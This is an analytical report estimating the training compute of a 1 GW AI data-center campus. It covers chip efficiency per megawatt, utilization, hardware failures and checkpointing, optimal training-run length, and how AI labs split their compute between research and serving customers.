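Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a clear example. It estimates that Google's Nebraska campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and computing capacity would rise 4.5-fold. The buildings all have the same estimated power, so the differences in capacity come from the chips:

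| Building | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |
| Whole campus | July 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,300 |

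In 2028 the campus as a whole would have less than half the computation per watt of its newest building. The first three buildings would use 60% of the power but provide 22% of the capacity. Today the campus has 840 H100-equivalents per MW, less than a third of the 2,900 per MW that a site full of Rubin GPUs would have at the lower power setting.

Buildings 4 and 5 are guesses. Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land, but construction hadn't started in May 2026. The projected chips are roughly in line with the trends. Building 5 would have about 1.7 times Rubin's capacity per megawatt two years after Rubin, an increase of 32% a year. This isn't independent support for the 33% rate, because Epoch's projection depends on assumptions about future chips.

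The effect on the 1 GW campus depends on how quickly it fills. Suppose it adds 250 MW of the newest chips each year from 2027 to 2030, chips improve by 33% a year, and the operator replaces nothing. The four groups would have 0.43, 0.57, 0.75 and 1 times the efficiency of the 2030 chips, for an average of 0.69. The campus would peak at 1.1e22 FLOP/s in FP8, which is 2.1 times the Rubin campus. With only 2030 chips, it would peak at 1.6e22 FLOP/s, or 3.1 times the Rubin campus. Faster improvement lowers the average, which is 0.73 at 26% a year and 0.65 at 40%.

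An operator can catch up by replacing old chips. In the same example, swapping the 2027 chips for 2030 ones would raise the campus's total by 21% without using more power. The gain at Omaha would be larger because its first chips are much older. Refilling buildings 1 and 2 with the chips projected for building 5 would raise the campus from 904,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.6 million.

Replacing old chips early makes sense if power is the constraint and new chips are plentiful, because new chips do more computation with the same electricity. If new chips are scarce, operators would rather put them in new buildings and keep the old chips running. New chips look likely to be scarce in the near term, since TrendForce expects shipments of high-bandwidth memory to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

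Existing buildings can also limit upgrades. A hall designed for 40 kW racks of H100s would need new cooling and power distribution to hold racks that draw 190 kW or more, so it may be more useful for other work. EPRI expects companies to move older training clusters to other jobs instead of leaving them idle, because they cost so much to build. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said at the 2025 Rubin Ultra announcement that Nvidia publishes its roadmap early because customers have to plan land and power two to three years ahead.

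## The share of peak performance a training run achieves

Accelerators never reach their data-sheet speed in a training run. The estimates for the 1 GW campus have so far assumed 35% of peak, which is normal when measured against the BF16 peak. Most published runs achieve 14–23% of the FP8 peak. Interruptions take another 3–10% of the time in clusters of up to about 32,000 GPUs, and could take far more in a cluster that fills a gigawatt campus.

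### How to calculate utilization

Utilization compares the FLOP that training a model requires with the most its chips could have done in the same time:

Utilization = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

The training FLOP depends only on the model and the amount of text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation again. That makes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter. The usual formula, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adds a term for attention:

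FLOP per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × model width × sequence length

Model width is how many numbers represent each token, and sequence length is how many tokens the model processes at once. Utilization excludes calculations that a chip repeats to save memory, so it can be low even when the chip is always busy.

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives nearly all the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For most of the run, it trained on 16,384 H100s, using sequences of 8,192 tokens and batches of 16.8 million tokens.

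- FLOP per token: 6 × 405e9 + 12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6e12
- FLOP per batch: 2.6e12 × 16.8e6 ≈ 4.4e19
- Time per batch at the BF16 peak: 4.4e19 ÷ (16,384 × 9.89e14) ≈ 2.7 seconds
- Time per batch at the 400e12 FLOP/s per GPU that Meta reports: about 6.7 seconds
- Utilization: 2.7 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 40% (Meta gives 41%)

At the H100's FP8 peak, the same batch would take 1.4 seconds, and utilization would be 20%, even though the run is unchanged. A utilization figure that doesn't state its number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of 2 on an H100 and 4.4 on a Rubin GPU.

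### What slows the chips

A chip has to read numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the same mixture-of-experts model on three types of Nvidia chip at ByteDance. Utilization fell as the chips got faster. The H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links, does 3.2 times as many FLOP/s as the older A100 but reads memory only 1.7 times as fast. Slow memory lowers utilization most in mixture-of-experts models, because sorting tokens among the experts takes a lot of memory traffic and adds almost no FLOP.

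Between the H100 and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold and FP8 speed 8.8-fold:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per 1,000 FLOP at the FP8 peak | Bytes per 1,000 FLOP at the BF16 peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| GB200, per GPU | 8 TB/s | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | Up to 22 TB/s | 1.3 | 5.5 |

If memory bandwidth were the only limit, an FP8 run that reached 35% of peak on H100s would reach about 26% on Rubin GPUs. A BF16 run wouldn't have this problem, since Rubin has more bandwidth per BF16 FLOP than the H100 does. Links between racks have fallen further behind peak FLOP/s than memory bandwidth has. They are four times as fast, at 1.6 Tb/s for each Rubin GPU compared with 400 Gb/s for each of Meta's H100s.

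Communication was the main bottleneck in ByteDance's mixture-of-experts training. It took 32% of the time in one internal model, because each layer has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and then collect the results. Software can avoid much of this delay by calculating on some data while other data is in transit. With that and other changes, Jin and colleagues trained a model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 H800s at 1.41 million tokens per second. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software, reached 0.75 million on the same hardware. Lower precision increases communication's share of the time, because it shortens the calculations more than the transfers.

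Pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers to different GPUs, adds idle time at both ends of every batch. The GPUs with the last layers wait for the first piece of the batch to arrive, and the GPUs with the first layers wait at the end. Developers reduce the wait by cutting each batch into more pieces and by giving each group of GPUs several separate slices of the model:

Idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (slices per group × pieces per batch)

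In a pipeline with 16 stages, 4 slices of the model per stage and each batch split into 32 pieces, idle time adds 12% to computing time. With 16 pieces, it adds 23%. Smaller pieces of work also lowered utilization for Llama 3, from 43% of peak on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, because the batch stayed the same size and each copy of the model got half as much of it. In ByteDance's tests, utilization fell from 32.5% on 240 GPUs to 27.9% on 1,440 for the same reason. Larger batches would fix this, but beyond a certain batch size a model learns less from each token.

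Uneven load across GPUs wastes time in mixture-of-experts models. If the busiest GPU receives 20% more tokens than the average, the average GPU sits idle for a sixth of that step. Jin and colleagues penalize uneven routing during training and drop some of the excess tokens.

Slow machines have the same effect. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that certain servers at ByteDance took about 10% longer than the others for the same calculations, and that removing them raised utilization by about 0.7 percentage points. The paper also traced a decline in utilization over the course of a run to code that ran at irregular moments, such as the routine that clears unused memory, so that some GPU was always late. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat made the GPUs lower their clock speeds.

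The MegaScale work also gives a rare breakdown of how much engineers can recover. It used a model with 175 billion parameters on 256 GPUs:

| Change | Utilization (BF16) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | 47.7% |
| Simpler layers, and attention limited to nearby tokens | +5.6 points |
| Communication during calculation | +6.2 points |
| Faster low-level routines | +1.7 points |
| Data loading and other fixes | +1.1 points |
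| Batches three times as large | +3.0 points |
| Result | 65.3% |

Some of these gains came from changes to the model itself, which another developer might not want. The system reached 55.2% of peak performance on 12,288 GPUs, ten percentage points less than on 256. Megatron-LM reached about 41% on 12,288 GPUs.

### Published utilization figures

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reached 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report about 450e12 FLOP/s per GPU on 98,000 H100s at Meta. The table lists these with the other runs. Its FP8 column divides each run's speed by the GPU's FP8 peak, which the A100 doesn't have.

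| Source | GPUs | Model | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 3,072 A100s | Dense | 52% | |
| Jiang and colleagues | 12,288 A100s | Dense | 55% | |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Dense | 41% | 20% |
| Jin and colleagues | 1,440 H800s | Mixture-of-experts | 28% | 14% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,000 H100s | Dense | 46% | 23% |

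The A100 rows show higher shares of peak, probably in part because that chip has more memory bandwidth per FLOP. The last row suggests that a cluster six times the size of Llama 3's can be just as efficient while everything is working.

EPRI reports that large training runs usually achieve 30–40% of peak performance, with no clear trend over time. That finding is based on Epoch AI's utilization estimates for only 22 models. The estimates rise by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Four years of growth at 1.1 would raise utilization from 35% to 51%, but the interval also allows for no growth. Better software seems to have roughly offset the losses from larger clusters and from the growing gap between arithmetic and memory speeds.

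Utilization may fall below 30–40% in FP8, as EPRI warns, and that would make a big difference to how much training the campus could do. DeepSeek-V3, which trained mostly in FP8, allows a rough check. It has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million H800-hours for the main run. That works out to 3.3e24 FLOP, or 17% of what the chips could have done at their FP8 peak. A dense model would probably do better, and frontier labs may have better software than anyone has published.

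For an FP8 run on Rubin GPUs, 20% therefore looks like a safer assumption than 35%. The campus with 300,000 of them would then do about 9e27 FLOP in 100 days instead of 1.6e28, which is still twice its total in BF16 at 41% of peak. For a 10 GW cluster of GB200s, Epoch AI applies a more optimistic 30% to what is effectively the FP8 peak and gets 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. At 20%, the total would be about 3e28.

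### Goodput and interruptions

The figures above describe chips in steady training, so they leave out lost time. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. A run's overall share of peak is utilization times goodput, so Llama 3's 41% utilization becomes about 37% at a goodput of 90%. An estimate based on total tokens and elapsed days already includes the lost time, so multiplying it by goodput would count the loss twice.

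Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3, 47 of them planned. It attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPU problems alone caused 59%. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and goodput stayed above 90%.

The run was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) cites that figure as the time between hardware failures, but it also counts the planned stops and software bugs. Hardware faults alone came about every 4 hours.

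In synchronous training, one failed GPU usually stops all the others. If each server fails *f* times a day on average, a cluster of *N* servers fails *N* × *f* times a day, and the average time between failures is

*M* = 1 ÷ (*N* × *f*) days.

Doubling the cluster halves *M*, the average time between failures. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t* ÷ *M*). *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a 91% chance that GPU failures alone will cause a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs to break down within three hours, which corresponds to an *M* of 75 minutes.

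Real clusters follow the rule only loosely. Meta's jobs on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes, which means nearly three times as many interruptions per server. A cluster that large was presumably less well broken in. Interruptions can also rise more slowly than the rule predicts. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, so a job with 16 times as many GPUs failed only about three times as often. Operators of large clusters put more effort into removing bad machines.

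| Cluster | Time between interruptions | Goodput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance, over 10,000 GPUs, published 2024 | Over 100 restarts in several weeks | Over 90% |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs for three months, published 2025 | Not given | 97% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs, published 2026 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything | 18 minutes | 44% (calculated) |
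| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, restarting one part | 18 minutes | 80% (calculated) |

Some faults are few but hard to deal with. In Meta's 32,000-GPU jobs, 37 interruptions came from chips that returned wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers traced the interruptions to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

### How often to save the model

After a failure, a run goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work, and saving too often means stopping a lot. Suppose each save halts training for *s* seconds, the run saves every *T* seconds, failures come every *M* seconds, and a restart takes *R* seconds. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so

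Share of time lost ≈ *s* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ 2*M* + *R* ÷ *M*

Only the first two terms depend on *T*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*sM*)

At that interval, saving and repeated work take equal time, and together they take a fraction √(2*s* ÷ *M*) of the time. Wan and colleagues measured *s* on 16,384 GPUs. Megatron-LM's ordinary save stopped training for 13 seconds, while ByteDance's system, which copies the data in the background, stopped it for 0.02 seconds.

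| Time between failures | Halt per save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 hours | 13 s | 8.5 minutes | 5.1% |
| 2.8 hours | 0.02 s | 20 s | 0.2% |
| 18 minutes | 13 s | 2.8 minutes | 16% |
| 18 minutes | 0.02 s | 7 s | 0.6% |

Developers have often saved checkpoints every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. With a failure every 2.8 hours and a 13-second halt for each save, a 30-minute interval loses nearly 10% of training time, about twice the minimum. Saving in the background makes it reasonable to save after every step, and ByteDance's system does so while slowing training by less than 0.9%. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs, so the 7-second interval in the last row isn't possible, but saving after every step would lose about 1%.

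### Restarts at 100,000 GPUs

Saving checkpoints more often doesn't reduce the time lost to restarts, the *R* ÷ *M* term, which is the main problem for the largest clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, even with spare machines standing by. Setting up the connections among GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Losing 10 minutes out of every 18 leaves a goodput of 44%, before subtracting the work lost since the last checkpoint.

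Meta divides the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model, so that one failure doesn't restart the whole run. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and restarts while the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. The returning group copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes nothing to that step. In small tests on 256 GPUs, groups leaving and rejoining had no lasting effect on how well the model learned.

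The 80% goodput is a calculation based on one test in which Meta deliberately killed a single group. It assumes that all training halts for 3 minutes per failure, and that 11 of the 12 groups keep working for the other 7 minutes of the repair:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

In the test, training halted for about 3 minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The 3-minute total seems to rely on fixes that Meta hadn't yet tested at full scale. With the measured halts, the same calculation gives about 72%.

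*SPARe* (2026) proposes spreading redundant calculations across the groups, so that others can cover for one that fails. In simulations of 600,000 H100s, about as many as the 1 GW campus would hold, this improved training time by 40–50% over simpler methods, but nobody has run such a job. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no published study had compared the main recovery methods on the same cluster.

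If Rubin GPUs fail as often as H100s, 300,000 of them would have an interruption about every 17 minutes at the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU jobs, and every 6 minutes at the rate of the 100,000-GPU cluster. A full restart would take up most or all of the time between interruptions, so a single training run across the campus has to continue through failures. At 80% goodput, the 9e27 FLOP would fall to about 7e27.

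### Reinforcement learning

All the figures so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software grades them, and the model learns from the results. Epoch AI expects that a 10 GW cluster would use much of its computation to generate such attempts and other synthetic data.

Memory bandwidth limits text generation more than it limits pretraining. In pretraining, a GPU reads a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. In generation, a model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read every active weight again for each new token. An H100 can read 3.35e12 one-byte FP8 weights per second, and each weight accounts for two FLOP per token, so with a single request it can do at most 6.7e12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its FP8 peak.

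Handling 64 requests together spreads each read over 64 tokens and raises the limit to 22%. On Rubin, the limit for 64 requests is 16%. Real systems fall below these limits because the chip also has to read a separate record of the earlier tokens for each request.

Low utilization during generation can make it take most of the chips' time in a reinforcement-learning run, even though it uses fewer FLOP than training. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a system generates at 5% of peak, trains at 35%, and trains once on each token, generation takes 70% of the chips' time and overall utilization is 14%. The 5% is only an illustration, since developers publish very little about utilization in large reinforcement-learning runs.

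The best available measurement is indirect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the generation of text by AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed came to support about 1.8 times as much generation, so peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast a campus can run agentic inference.

Failures matter less, though. The attempts are independent of each other, so a broken server loses its own attempts and the rest continue.

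### Why idle computing doesn't free much power

A run at 40% of peak performance draws more than 40% of peak power, because chips that wait for memory keep their memory and much of their circuitry active. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew a median of 78% of its rated power while training a language model, and 18% when idle. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) adds that cooling, networking and power conversion run in the background however little the chips do. Its figure of 30–40% for typical utilization is similar to Epoch's range, but the two aren't comparable because Nowicka's figure describes how much of a shared cluster its customers keep busy.

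EPRI expects higher utilization to have little or no effect on peak power, so a site with a fixed connection could get more computation from the same supply. Software that raised a run from 20% to 30% of peak performance would give the campus 50% more computation, as much as adding 500 MW would.

A complete halt in training frees power, but only briefly. If a failure stopped a run on all 590,000 H100s that fit on the 1 GW campus, the servers' draw would fall by about 450 MW, judging by the Brookhaven readings. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, the software that smooths such drops lengthened the halt by 45 seconds.

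Text generation often leaves much of a GPU's rated power unused, so a campus that mostly does reinforcement learning could hold more GPUs than one that mostly does pretraining.

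## How long a run lasts and how much of the campus it gets

The last two factors in the formula, duration and the share of the campus used, depend more on a developer's choices than on its hardware. Most of the largest runs with published durations took about 100 days, and a run much longer than nine months would probably be overtaken by one that started later. A single run may use a whole site, but it seldom uses all of a developer's computers. A 100-day run on Rubin GPUs using half of the 1 GW campus would perform about 3.6e27 FLOP.

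### How long training runs have lasted

Training runs have grown longer since 2010. EPRI puts the growth at 26% a year among notable models, a group that includes record-setting, highly cited and widely used ones. Among models in the top ten by training compute at release, it has been around 50% a year since 2018. Two other fits by Epoch AI give 20% a year among notable models, excluding those that fine-tune an existing model, and 40% a year since 2020 among language models that were in the top five by compute.

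The table lists some of the language models in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Published | Days of training | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1e23 FLOP |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5e24 FLOP |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8e24 FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0e25 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8e25 FLOP |
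| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5e26 FLOP |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7e24 FLOP |

Most of the growth in the length of frontier training runs came before GPT-4. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for about the same number of days. If run length had grown 40% a year, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. The plateau is uncertain because some of the durations are rough. EPRI thinks Grok 3 may have taken around 120 days, and Epoch AI estimates 90–165 days for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024.

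The two longest runs in the table used far less compute than the frontier models. Falcon-180B took nearly twice as long as GPT-4 to do less than a fifth of the computation. A developer with fewer chips can make up part of the difference by training for longer.

Few training durations have been published for the newest models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. A single duration also describes these models less well, because developers now follow pretraining with a substantial phase of reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this later training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

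Reinforcement learning, the second phase, can take a larger share of a run's time than of its FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning runs at half the speed of pretraining. If it needs 30% as many FLOP as a 100-day pretraining run, it adds 60 days on the same chips. The paper's appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, and at that midpoint the phase would take more than 130 days.

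Time limits on post-training, the stage after pretraining, may already have reduced total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI could have used more compute by scaling up GPT-5's post-training, but that would have taken longer. Epoch thinks market pressure is probably why OpenAI didn't wait.

### The longest run worth doing

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now with today's chips and algorithms, or wait for better ones and train for less time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this choice into a formula. Suppose a fixed budget buys *H* FLOP/s at time zero, and this amount grows at a continuous rate *r*. A run that starts at time *S* and must finish by time *T* then does

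*H* × e^(*rS*) × (*T* − *S*) FLOP.

Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives

*T* − *S* = 1 ÷ *r*.

If the finish date is fixed, starting a run one day later makes each remaining day more productive by a fraction *r* ÷ 365, where *r* is the yearly rate of improvement, but it also shortens the run by a day. The gain and the loss balance when the run is 1 ÷ *r* years long. A longer run would do less training than one that started later and finished on the same date.

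Better algorithms count in the same way as better chips, since they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The continuous rates of improvement for chips and algorithms add together. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so something that triples every year has a rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Sevilla and colleagues used 0.281 a year for chips and 0.541 for algorithms, which gives 1 ÷ 0.822 = 1.22 years, or the 14–15 months usually quoted from their work. The algorithm figure came from a study of computer vision that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They called this figure the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected it was too low.

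Newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI now uses threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, which gives

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

The old result is just outside Epoch's 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Other figures give similar answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, ranging from a halving of the required compute every eight months to the roughly fourfold yearly gain suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the two ends of that range imply 9.0 and 7.1 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts recent growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. Combining that with threefold algorithmic progress a year gives 8.0 months.

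The value of a run also changes little near the ideal length, so a developer can stop about two months early with only a small loss. With *r* at 1.40, the ideal run lasts about 260 days. A 200-day run is worth 97% as much, a 400-day run 90%, and a 100-day run 71%.

### When the power and the chips are fixed

On a campus that is already full, waiting doesn't bring better chips. Only the algorithms improve, so the chip term drops out and the longest useful run is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If the operator refilled the campus with new chips for every run, the chip term would return as the rate of improvement per watt, since power is the limit. At 26% a year, the longest useful run would be 9.0 months.

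| What improves while the developer waits | Yearly improvement | Longest useful run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips per dollar only, 2022 estimate | 1.32× | 3.6 years |
| Chips per dollar and algorithms, 2022 estimates | 1.32× and 1.72× | 14.6 months |
| Chips per dollar and algorithms, current estimates | 1.35× and 3× | 8.6 months |
| Fixed power, new chips for each run | 1.26× and 3× | 9.0 months |
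| Fixed power, installed chips | 3× | 10.9 months |
| Fixed power, installed chips, faster algorithms | 4× | 8.7 months |

A fixed campus therefore extends the limit by only about two months, because algorithms account for most of the improvement. The limit would be longer if developers could adopt new algorithms partway through a run. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the training recipe is mostly fixed at the start, which seems reasonable for pretraining but less so for the reinforcement learning that follows.

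The calculation also covers only the day the model comes out. A lab that trains one model after another on the same chips has to rely on each one until the next is ready. If every run lasts *L* years, the newest model's recipe is *L* years old at release and 2*L* years old when its successor arrives, or 1.5*L* on average. The run length that maximizes average quality over that period, measured on a log scale, is 2/(3*r*). With threefold algorithmic progress per year, the best length falls from 10.9 to 7.3 months.

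### Why developers choose shorter runs

Developers have mostly stopped well before these limits, and they don't seem to plan runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, from a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI, tested the formula on 95 past runs. The average run used a GPU model that was 2.5 years old, which cut FLOP per dollar by about half, and expensive runs didn't use newer GPUs than cheaper ones. Within a given year, longer runs didn't use worse hardware, though they should have if developers were trading hardware quality for run length. When asked, members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said nobody can predict jumps in hardware well enough to plan around them.

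The post still found most of the formula's upper bounds plausible. Its crude estimate was that training runs before 2030 would last at most about six months. That looks too low as a hard limit, since OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days.

In reply to the post, Sevilla agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Sevilla still thinks a limit of roughly a year on run length should hold while chips and algorithms improve this quickly. EPRI lists eight major releases by leading labs between March 2024 and February 2025, so several rival models would have come out during a nine-month run in that period.

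The risk of a failed run has a similar effect. Software recovers from most hardware faults by returning to a saved copy, but a mistake in the data or the model's design can force a developer to discard months of work. If a run has a constant chance *h* per year of ending this way, the expected result is multiplied by e^(−*hL*), and the best length becomes 1 ÷ (*r* + *h*). For illustration, a 5% risk each month makes *h* about 0.6 and cuts the best length on a fixed campus from 10.9 months to 7.1.

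Occupying a site for a run also costs far more than the electricity. The H100 version of the 1 GW campus would use 1.4 billion GPU-hours in 100 days. At the $1.50–3 per hour that Epoch AI assumes for 2024 rentals, those hours would cost $2–4 billion, compared with about $380 million for power.

### Why scarce power favors longer ones

A developer that can't get a second gigawatt can train for 200 days instead of 100 and do the same number of FLOP. Duration has already done a good part of this work, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. EPRI writes the relationship as

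Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency).

If training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency by 40% and run duration by 26%, power has to grow 2.3-fold a year. If run duration stayed constant, power would have to grow 2.9-fold a year, and after five years the largest run would need more than three times as much power as it would if durations had kept growing.

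EPRI expects duration to grow by 10–20% a year through 2030. At 15%, today's 100 days would double to 200 by 2030. That seems reasonable for a site with fixed power, because 200 days is below every limit in the table above and captures most of the benefit of a longer run. Epoch AI points out in its summary of the EPRI work that when durations stop growing, developers may accept slower growth in compute, since bigger power connections are hard to get.

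### What else the computers are doing

Final training runs account for a small share of AI companies' spending on computing. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, unreleased models, and inference for customers.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Final runs, as a share of R&D spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
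| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Not published |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not published |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third | Not published |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not given | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not given | 12.3% |

The 2024 figures for OpenAI are Epoch AI's estimates from press reports of documents shown to investors, and the even split in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 row is from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, and its 2026 row is from its IPO filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Denain and Wu calculated the last column using the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers.

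These percentages measure spending. Denain and Wu note that final runs keep their chips busier than experiments do, so a final run's share of the FLOP is higher than its share of spending. Denain and Wu's range of results is also hard to interpret. A company that can copy the leaders' methods should need fewer experiments, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, though that calculation understates the share.

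A run's share of yearly spending also understates its share of the fleet while it is under way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s, or 20–50% of the fleet. A run that uses a third of the fleet for a third of the year uses only 11% of the year's computing, which is broadly consistent with the small share of spending.

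A training run can take a much larger share of one campus than of a company's whole fleet, because a company with several sites can run its experiments and serve its customers elsewhere. Grok 3 used at least 100,000 H100s at Colossus, xAI's Memphis site, which was about all the site had at first. Devoting most of a gigawatt campus to one run will become easier as fleets grow. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so 1 GW was more than half of its fleet. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5–6 GW for the end of 2026, when 1 GW would be about a fifth, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

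But other demand for chips reduces the share of a campus that a training run gets. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of its successor, Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, but xAI can't use all of that capacity for its own runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that experiments would become the largest use of computing at a leading lab in 2027, at 35%, with training runs at about 20%.

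### Buildings that open in stages

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and its buildings can begin operating before the site is complete. Colossus doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs after it opened, and EPRI could not tell how many were running when xAI trained Grok 4. Dividing a site's final power by the power per chip can therefore overstate how many chips an early run had.

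Suppose the 1 GW campus opens in four buildings of 250 MW, 90 days apart, with the same chips in each. A 100-day run that ends on the day the fourth building opens would start with two buildings and could add the third ten days later. It would get the equivalent of 72.5 days on the whole campus. If the run couldn't add chips after it started, it would get 50 days. Starting when the fourth building opens would give it the full 100 days, but the model would be finished 100 days later.

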